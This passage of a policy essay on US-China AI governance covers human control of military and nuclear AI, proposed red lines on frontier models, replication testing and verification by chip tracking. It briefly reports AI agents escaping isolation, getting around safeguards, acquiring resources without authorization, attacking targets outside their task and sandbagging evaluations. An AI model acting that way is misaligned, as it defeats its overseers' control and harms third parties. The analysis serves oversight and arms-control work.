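Officials and scholars use "human control" to mean at least four different limits. Apart from the 2024 nuclear principle, the main proposals come from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. The Straits Times describes their proposals in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

| Limit on | Who proposes it | What would count as a breach | What it would still allow |
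|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, since 2024; Jiang would make it an explicit red line | A machine orders a launch that no human has decided on | AI that analyses warnings and drafts options for the person who decides |
| Attacks on nuclear command systems | Sisson and Jiang | An AI system attacks the rival's nuclear command network without a human order | The same attack on a commander's order |
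| Cyberattacks on vital infrastructure | Sisson and Jiang | An AI system starts an attack on, for example, a power grid by itself | An attack that a human orders, at least in Sisson's version |
| Autonomous weapons in general | Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account; Chinese diplomats, in looser terms | Unclear until someone defines "major" and "involved" | Probably small autonomous strikes |

RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the nuclear limit in the 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover AI inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network of sensors, computers and links that carries warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president believed it and ordered a launch, the launch would not breach the statement, because a human made the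 decision.

The president in that example might have little time to doubt the report. Leaders may have only minutes under launch-on-warning, a policy of firing before the enemy's missiles land, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* found that China is building early-warning systems that would allow such a policy, which gives it more reason to let AI process the data.

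A ban on all AI in nuclear systems is unlikely. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls it unrealistic in a collection of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, and says both countries should also consider the possible benefits. He proposes that they break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, assess the risk at each one and look for red lines both could accept. One such red line might be that no warning reaches a leader based only on an AI system's output.

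### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Sisson and Jiang published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* shortly before the Washington summit. Both belong to a Track II dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to Brookings (2025), its members agreed on human control of nuclear launches before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle, so the group has previously anticipated what the governments would accept. Neither government has publicly endorsed the new proposals.

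Sisson would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. The attack on Hugging Face had already made it easy to believe that a system could exceed its instructions. It also shows that the armed forces need not be involved, because a company's test agents could break Sisson's rule by getting into a power grid's systems without being told to.

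Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, with further protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. He therefore wants a military hotline for AI incidents.

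His example shows a gap that negotiators would have to close. A program that blocks hostile traffic at the edge of its own network threatens nobody, but one that traces the traffic to its source and disables the computer there has entered another country's network. A workable rule could let machines block traffic but require a human to order any counterattack.

Both proposals on nuclear command systems have a more serious weakness. They forbid a machine to start an attack on these systems but allow a commander to order one. If technicians in Beijing found an American program in their nuclear command network, they could prove it was there but not that it had been sent without a human order, which is what would make it a breach. Violations of a flat ban on such intrusions would be much easier to establish. But both sides would have to give up more, since their armed forces probably want to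 keep the option for wartime and their spies would like to gather intelligence from these networks in peacetime.

### Thirty seconds to decide

Jiang wants the two countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that "meaningful" has come to mean "appropriate levels of human judgment" in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, and that this wording is still open to different readings. The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires senior officials to review certain weapons before they are developed and before they are fielded.

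Even the Brookings and Tsinghua experts wrote parallel American and Chinese glossaries instead of settling on one set of definitions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that they did this so each side could at least see what the other meant.

It is unclear whether an officer's approval of an AI system's recommendation counts as human control when the officer has little time to assess it. For example, a system might classify several approaching aircraft as an attack and recommend firing on the ship that launched them, and an officer in a coastal command post might approve with only 30 seconds to decide.

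It was by Bessent's wording, since a human was involved. It would also meet the standard in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), in which ARI, an American advocacy group, asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Annett and Giordano would disagree. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), they argue that by the time an AI system asks a person to approve a particular strike, it is already far too late. If they are right, a longer countdown would not help much, because the choices that matter come earlier, when commanders decide where the system may operate and what it may recommend.

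An officer's control over a decision to fire depends on more than the time available. Thirty seconds may be enough to catch an obvious mistake if the officer has a separate radar picture, can see why the system reached its conclusion and knows that nothing will fire without approval. But if the screen shows only the words "hostile, 94%", the missile will fire unless the officer objects, and the last 200 recommendations were all correct, the officer is unlikely to object and has little control despite being "involved". Specialists call the tendency to accept a machine's answer automation bias. It is one of the concerns that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, discussed in an interview described in the Strauss Center's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*.

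Armed forces could use exercises to measure whether officers meaningfully check an AI system's recommendations. They could insert 20 false recommendations into 100 drills without telling the officers which ones were false. Officers who rejected 16 of the 20 while approving most of the sound ones would be providing a useful check. If they rejected only one, their approval would be a formality. The two governments could agree on this method but keep their own scores secret, because a rival could use the scores to judge how easy the officers are to fool.

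A definition based on this case would require evidence from outside the system that makes the recommendation, enough time to check it, and a person's approval before any strike. It would need an exception for shooting down incoming missiles, when even five seconds may be too long. ARI's proposal excludes time-critical defence and lets commanders obtain waivers. Between two nuclear powers, the exception should allow shooting down the incoming missile but not attacking the ship that fired it, because otherwise it would also cover the officer's case.

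### Are these limits too cheap to matter?

The usual objection is that such promises may waste diplomats' time because both sides would behave that way without them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes this argument about the decision to use nuclear weapons. An elected leader who proposed giving that decision to a machine could expect to lose office, and only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". The article argues that authoritarian leaders are less willing than elected ones to hand over such power, and cites China's "Chairman Responsibility System", which governs who may order a nuclear launch.

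Sullivan replies that with Beijing "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". The history of the talks partly supports him. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) still listed a Chinese commitment to keep humans in the loop on nuclear command among the things Washington wanted from talks. Beijing did not agree until five months later, even though the principle had always served its own interests.

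A government that would gain nothing by breaking a promise needs no inspectors to keep it, and this is roughly true of the promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That partly answers Sheena Chestnut Greitens of the Strauss Center, who asked Horowitz how meaningful these pledges are when the use of AI in nuclear command is so hard to verify. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* argues more generally that human-control rules need internationally verifiable commitments behind them. That need is much greater for autonomous weapons in general, because the faster side may win the battle and each side therefore has a real motive to cheat. The fact that the nuclear promise has held is not a reason to assume that a promise about "major military actions" will hold too.

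The 2024 statement has been a fairly successful precedent. Sisson and Jiang build on it, and Sun proposes extending it to Britain, France and Russia, and to other strategic weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, a president from the other party has also gone beyond it, though it is impossible to say whether the statement led to that. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have still not formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions. It also argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would stay relevant for years, however fast the models change.

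Limits can reduce the number of accidents but make each remaining one more likely to be misread as an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without any rule a country would suffer ten intrusions into its nuclear command network over a decade, six of them machine accidents and four deliberate. A ban on machine-started attacks leads both sides to restrain their systems, and the accidents fall from six to one. Halving the number of alarms is a clear gain, but four of the remaining five are deliberate, so the chance that any one alarm is a real attack rises from 40% to 80%. The same effect would appear whenever a rule prevented accidents without reducing deliberate attacks. A country would then be more likely to retaliate after any accident that did occur, which is a good reason to agree on Jiang's hotline along with his red lines.

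### Both militaries are adding AI

Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in February that the nuclear principle was an important point of agreement, even as both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. These are compatible because a military can have a human make the launch decision while machines prepare more and more of the information that person sees.

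Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before its adversaries do. He fears that without clear limits on AI, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on its recommendations. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, citing American and Israeli strikes on Iran as an example.

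The United States is moving in the same direction. On 30 September, five days after Xi's state visit ended, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them as part of an effort to triple its spending on autonomous warfare. These plans are consistent with the understanding Bessent described, since a human could still order every major operation, but machines will decide far more of what happens after the order.

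Washington has also resisted limits that a company tried to set. When Anthropic insisted on keeping its Claude model out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the government told agencies to phase out the company's products (Jiang, 2026, *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*). The dispute was partly over who gets to set such limits, so it does not prove that Washington would refuse to set its own.

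None of the four limits covers the use of AI to track nuclear forces. The Washington Times reported testimony to a congressional commission that AI can sift huge amounts of sensor data to track mobile missiles on land and submarines at sea. In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian writes that a country that doubts its nuclear forces would survive a first strike may feel it must use them or lose them. AI would have made that decision more dangerous even though humans were in full control of it.

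Liao told VOA that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". Congress could ask for some of these scenarios when it considers the Pentagon's new command. The Pentagon hopes to open the command by October 2027 but needs lawmakers' approval first, according to *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither has passed, but lawmakers could make similar requirements a condition of approving the command. That would give Beijing a published American standard to compare with its own.

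## Limits on building and releasing dangerous models

The attack on Hugging Face began in a company's own tests, so military limits would not have prevented it. To prevent accidents like this, the two governments would have to limit what companies may build or release. Chinese and Western scientists have already drafted such limits together. Turning them into rules is harder, because someone has to decide what counts as a violation, who judges it and what happens after one.

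### What the scientists proposed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists and governance specialists from China and the West. At the first meeting, in Britain in October 2023, participants called for red lines that, if crossed, would require a developer to shut down an AI system and all its copies immediately, but they did not say where the lines should be. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao signed a statement that set out five red lines. The last column of the table below lists questions they left unanswered.

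| Subject | What no AI system should do | What a rule would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | What counts as approval |
| Power-seeking | Act to unduly increase its power and influence | How much is "unduly" |
| Weapons | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | How much is "substantially", and compared with what |
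| Cyberattack | Be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

Most of these limits concern what a system is able to do, but the one on power-seeking concerns only what it does. The difference matters most for hacking, because a limit on the ability to hack would also rule out its defensive uses. At its July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, the group asked governments to consider both a system's capabilities and its tendency to use them.

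Zeng, Guan and colleagues want red lines to constrain the people and organizations behind advanced AI, as well as the systems themselves, because an AI system cannot sign an agreement or pay a fine.

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures and over 70 organizations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Their examples included self-replication, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but they left the final list to governments. Some later treaty proposals would ban superintelligence outright.

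With only weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement, so the Call will almost certainly miss its deadline. An agreement without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading companies. According to Pekingnology, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told the Capitol Hill discussion in the spring that international efforts had achieved so little because the risks are very uncertain, the technology changes faster than the rules, and geopolitics keeps the main AI countries apart. The Call's breadth probably also made agreement harder, because many governments want to keep their surveillance systems and autonomous weapons.

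### Three ways to draw a line

A threshold can depend on how much computing went into a model, what the model can do in tests, or what it has actually done.

| Threshold | What it measures | When it warns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train the model | Before training starts | It misses small, efficient models and catches harmless large ones |
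| Capability in tests | What the model can do under set conditions | During training or before release | Weak testing, or a model that holds back, makes the score too low |
| Observed behaviour | What the model did, in use or in an experiment | After it has happened | The harm may already be done, and people dispute the cause |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. Lawmakers chose these thresholds to decide which developers must test their models, report incidents or publish safety plans, and neither law forbids training a model above them.

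Compute gives the earliest warning because a developer has to plan a large training run and reserve the chips well in advance. But it measures the effort that goes into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters (the internal values the model uses for each step) times the number of word fragments in the training text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments for V3, which it released in December 2024. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold, yet V3 competed with leading American models of the time.

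A fixed limit on training compute also becomes less effective every year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to reason, neither of which adds to the computing power used in training.

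A shared ceiling on compute would probably stop American developers first because, as Chan notes in *China is scared of AI* (2026), Chinese companies come close to the best American models with limited computing power. Washington is therefore unlikely to accept one. Compute works better for choosing which models to test, provided each side can estimate the other's compute from outside.

Capability tests treat American and Chinese models more equally, but a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill. The testers may not have found the right instructions or tools, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Officials in both countries know about the last problem. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, guidance published by a national standards committee, lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier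 AI risk looks different from America’s*.

The same framework covers other observable behaviour. 郑 (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, mentions models that acquire resources without authorization, get around safeguards or break out of isolation. OpenAI's agents did all three in July. A rule based on such behaviour would have been easy to apply to them, but it would not have protected Hugging Face.

A sensible agreement would use all three measures for different purposes. It could use the amount of compute to decide which models need testing, use the test results to decide whether a developer may release a model, and require a shutdown if a model behaves dangerously.

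### Making a rule out of "no self-replication"

Both models in the Fudan experiment could copy themselves, which already breaks the scientists' limit on self-copying if it is read literally, but neither had to escape from anywhere to do so. The rule has to describe the dangerous kind of self-copying, in which a model takes its own files from a guarded server, obtains computing power elsewhere, starts a working copy there and keeps it running, all without human help.

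AISI, the British testing body, divides the problem in much the same way. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues, has 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's files, setting up on new computers and staying there. The best models tested could rent cloud computers and copy files out when security was simple, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

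AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. AISI cautioned that the models would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had not seen one try to self-replicate spontaneously. Those models are now more than a year old, and Mythos has since taken over a simulated network, which suggests that current models would do better.

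The 60% is a success rate on separate tasks, not the chance of a complete escape. If replication took four steps and a model had a 60% chance of completing each one, it would complete all four in 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of attempts. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%. Both results assume that one failure does not make the next more likely, which favours the model. A score on separate tasks is a good early warning, but the red line should depend on a test of the whole sequence in a sealed imitation of a data centre.

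The governments would then have to choose a passing score. They could not require zero risk, because, as Zeng Yi told the Capitol Hill discussion, "we cannot create a 100% safe AI", perhaps for mathematical reasons. If they tolerated a success rate of up to 1%, ten failed attempts would prove very little, because a model with a true rate of 1% would fail all ten about 90% of the time. They would need about 300 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

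That test would often block safer models. A model with a true success rate of 0.2% would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts, in which case the testers would block it. Running more attempts would let them reduce both kinds of error. If they ran 1,000 attempts and allowed up to four successes, a model with a true rate of 1% would pass about 3% of the time, and they would wrongly block a model with a rate of 0.2% about 5% of the time.

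Even a 1% chance that an agent copies itself out may be too high. About 1,200 agents were in contact during OpenAI's tests in July, and at that rate about twelve would be expected to succeed. Keeping the expected number below one would require a rate under 0.08%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,600 attempts without a success. It would take less testing to use conditions easier than those in a real data centre, with weaker security and no defenders. Models would then begin to succeed in the test well before they could escape from a real data centre.

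The developer should not be the only tester, since it loses money if its model is blocked. The Commerce Department's testing centre could run the test in the United States, and a state-backed institute could run it in China by the same method. Both would need to test the model with its safeguards off and give it the best tools available. They should also give it a little extra training on similar tasks and test it again. If its score jumped, it might have been performing below its ability before.

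The test should take place before the developer connects the model to the internet for its own work, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the main model involved was still unreleased. Such a test would be new for both countries. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms and assess risks before launch, but that no outside evaluator has a continuing role inside a Chinese laboratory. Amodei has proposed such a role in American laboratories, with checkpoints when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities, but no US law requires it.

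The finished rule might read:

Before a developer connects a new frontier model to the internet or releases it, the national testing body runs the full replication test 1,000 times with the model's safeguards off. If the model succeeds five times or more, the developer keeps it offline and does not release it, and the developer's government informs the other government within 72 hours. The developer may change the model and submit it again. If a copy is running outside the developer's control, the developer shuts down every copy it can reach.

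The last sentence would be of little use for an open-weight model, because thousands of people may hold copies. The only real protection for such a model is the test before release. Almost all Chinese models are open, so Chinese companies would have more to lose from a failed test. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure against open models as a backdoor attempt to restrain its AI industry, and note that American policy encourages such models too. One test for every frontier model, open or closed, would be easier to defend than a special rule for open ones.

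Self-improvement, the other half of the scientists' red line, would be much harder to test. Chan writes that companies in both countries are working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. As long as people approve each step, the companies can claim to respect the red line, even if the approval becomes a formality. Chinese companies think a runaway version of this process is still far off, because they have less computing power and progress more slowly. Beijing may therefore feel little urgency about a limit, although for now it would give up less than Washington by accepting one.

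### OpenAI crosses its own line

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra and paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI classified the model as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing it two days later.

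The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get its full capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI plans to widen that access over time.

The Beijing statement rules out AI systems that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, so by its wording OpenAI should probably not have had such a model. OpenAI's own framework was more permissive. The 2025 version required the company to halt development at the Critical level only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company itself decided what was adequate.

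Reaching Critical led to precautions instead of a prohibition, so it is a threshold and not a red line. OpenAI wrote the definition, decided that Astra met it and judged its own safeguards good enough. The company deserves some credit for announcing a result that it might have kept quiet. It later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A limit that the developer interprets can still change what it does, but a rival government cannot count on that limit because the developer can also reinterpret it.

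AISI's tests show how much the Astra release depends on its safeguards. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Ordinary users get the model with its filters on, so these rates don't apply to them. AISI reported the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

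In June, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the order came three days after Fable's release and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model from the public. The government has since lifted the controls on Fable but still limits Mythos 5 to approved American users.

In that case, someone other than the developer made the decision. But the government had not published a limit that Fable had to stay below, so neither Anthropic nor Beijing could have predicted the order. An agreed red line would need a published limit and someone other than the developer to judge whether a model exceeds it.

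### Graded levels or a fixed line

The closest Chinese counterpart to OpenAI's levels is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization.

| | OpenAI | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower level | High: safeguards before release | Yellow line: stronger safeguards and controlled release |
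| Top level | Critical: safeguards during development as well | Red line: suspend development, release or both |
| Who decides | OpenAI | The developer that uses the framework |
| Top level reached? | Yes, by Astra in September 2026 | Not in the laboratory's tests of July 2025 |

The Chinese top level is stricter as written because it leads to a suspension. But the Shanghai laboratory builds models itself, so it would have the same conflict of interest as OpenAI. The two systems might also classify the same model differently. Astra without its filters looks like a candidate for the red zone, but a developer that took the filters into account could argue for the yellow zone.

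Liu Chong argues that AI is developing too fast for anyone to fix a clear line between safe and dangerous, and he prefers responses that become stronger as the risk grows. He published this proposal just after the Washington summit, according to 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. Liu directs research on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. His views are not official policy, but people close to the government probably read them.

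Liu would start with a shared vocabulary for governments, companies and researchers in both countries. They would have to agree on how much autonomy is dangerous, which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident, and when developers should slow down or stop training, but they would not have to share model parameters or adopt the same industrial policy. He also thinks that a few leading companies should not set the direction of AI governance, and that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because many of their best models are closed. OpenAI's handling of Astra is a fair example of what worries him.

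The history of self-replication tests supports part of his case. If the governments had banned self-copying in 2024, the Fudan result would have put two fairly harmless models in violation, and officials would have had to ignore the ban or enforce it for no good reason. A shared vocabulary would also prevent a basic misunderstanding about the word "unsafe". Chan writes that China's AI rules mostly address political and social risks, including what chatbots say about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. American officials could not accept a red line against "unsafe" models if the word covered such speech.

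But graded levels are easiest to weaken when they matter most. By the time a model nears the top level, its developer has paid for the training, its rivals are close behind, and both governments may be afraid of losing the lead. Unless they have agreed in advance what happens at that level, they all have a reason to raise the threshold a little. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

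Anthropic's policy did contain a final stop, however, and the company removed it unilaterally. A stop is hard to rely on if the party it restrains can change it alone. Two governments could make a stop more durable by agreeing that neither may change it without the other's consent. They could still withdraw, but they would have to do so openly, whereas a company can raise a level by quietly reinterpreting its own definition.

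Liu's position allows for this, since he lists the point at which training should stop among the things to agree on. Other Chinese specialists are more favourable to red lines. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, 李, the head of CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, says healthy competition needs multilateral rules that cap its intensity or draw red lines for it. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a senior Chinese legal scholar has argued that the central government should be able to pause the development or use of AI systems that pose existential risks. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao wants the two countries to recognize each other's red lines on military AI.

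The two positions are compatible if the governments fix the consequence of crossing a red line but keep the test for it up to date. A proposal in China-US Focus would have a joint committee of officials and outside experts revise the indicators and tests for dangerous autonomy, power-seeking and hostility to humans. Under the replication rule above, the committee could change the simulated data centre every year as models and defences improved, but it could not let a developer release a model that had failed the test.

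MacCarthy and Schonander would leave all of this for later, because they think the dialogue should not yet aim even for shared norms. Definitions may be possible sooner, since neither country would give up a capability by agreeing on what counts as dangerous autonomy or a security incident. An agreement on when to stop training would be a much larger concession, because it would be the first limit either government had accepted on what its companies may build.

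## How compliance could be checked

Neither government is likely to stop training a model unless it can tell whether the other has stopped too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, distinguishes the computing a country declares from the computing it might hide. Inspectors would need to know whether anyone is secretly conducting a large training run, whether declared data centres do the work their owners claim, and whether companies test and safeguard their models as promised. The system would be only about as effective as the weakest of these checks, because a cheat would exploit that one.

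Most proposals concentrate on chips. Data and algorithms fit on a disk, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which need space and electricity and come from very few factories. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out a plan that later work builds on. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep records that explained each snapshot. Governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could collect a large number unnoticed.

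### Counting chips

Chips are easiest to count before they leave the factory. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If this tracking failed, they could halt production. China has its own chip factories, so Beijing would have to admit inspectors to them too.

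Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research organization Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect further work to account for most of the rest but leave roughly a million unexplained. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has matched only 15% of the chips to the buildings that house them.

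A register of chips would take fairly little work to check. Suppose a country registers a million chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips picked at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the country had moved only 1,000, they would need to pick about 3,000 for the same chance. Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons, so owners would have to keep broken ones or prove that they had destroyed them. Checking the register would also not reveal chips that the country never declared.

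Inspectors could check the locations of some chips from abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a test that uses the time a chip takes to answer trusted servers to limit how far away it could be. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts the key could fake the chip's location. The 2026 paper suggests testing such methods on exported chips and using them for AI agreements later. That would give American officials useful experience, but the Chinese government would first see the technology used to enforce export controls that it calls coercion.

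### Finding a hidden data centre

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, gives an idea of what inspectors would be looking for. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. With 100,000 chips, the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so the data centre draws about 140 megawatts (MW).

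A satellite can spot a data centre of that size without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data centre above about 10 MW (10,000 H100s, by their slightly lower estimate of power use) needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. They cite a test in which software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below it. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment similar to that of hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW limit comes from that one test, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres.

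Electricity records help less. A power company can easily see a constant load of 10 MW, but smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Foreign inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation.

These estimates assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one near the upper end would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues write that building underground or underwater would involve more contractors, any of whom might reveal the site.

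### Fewer chips every year

As training becomes more efficient, inspectors will have to look for smaller sites. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take a ninth as many in two years. A developer could then train it in 29 days with about 11,000 chips and 16 MW. A year later, training it in the same time would take about 3,700 chips and 5 MW, and the site would be too small to identify reliably from satellite images.

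Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give a range of about five to 14 months for their eight-month halving time. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computing needed for image recognition halved every 16 months. The table applies these rates to the example.

| Computing needed halves every | Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after two years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
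|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3,600 chips, 5 MW | 17 months |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 11,000 chips, 16 MW | 25 months |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 12,500 chips, 18 MW | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 30,000 chips, 43 MW | 47 months |
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 35,000 chips, 50 MW | 53 months |

Satellites could therefore help detect such a run for another year and a half to more than four years. A cheat could shorten that period by training for longer on fewer chips. With 10,000 H100s, today's run would take about 290 days instead of 29. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years 1,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 320 days, in a building that draws less than 2 MW. The longer run would give informants and intelligence agencies more time to notice it, though.

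A lower limit on training would be harder to enforce from the start. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the lowest limit, a run needs only 1,000 H100s for 29 days, which satellites would probably miss even now. As training becomes more efficient, governments will have to lower their limit to keep covering the same capability, and each reduction will bring more companies and universities under inspection.

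In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how computing power grows during a pause. As each country acquires more chips, a secret project can catch up with the paused frontier sooner, so the other side has less time to respond. In Gan's model, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if both countries carry out matching, verified safety research, and until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The exact months depend on the model's assumptions, but an agreement based on today's computing needs should set a review date within two years.

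### Inside a declared data centre

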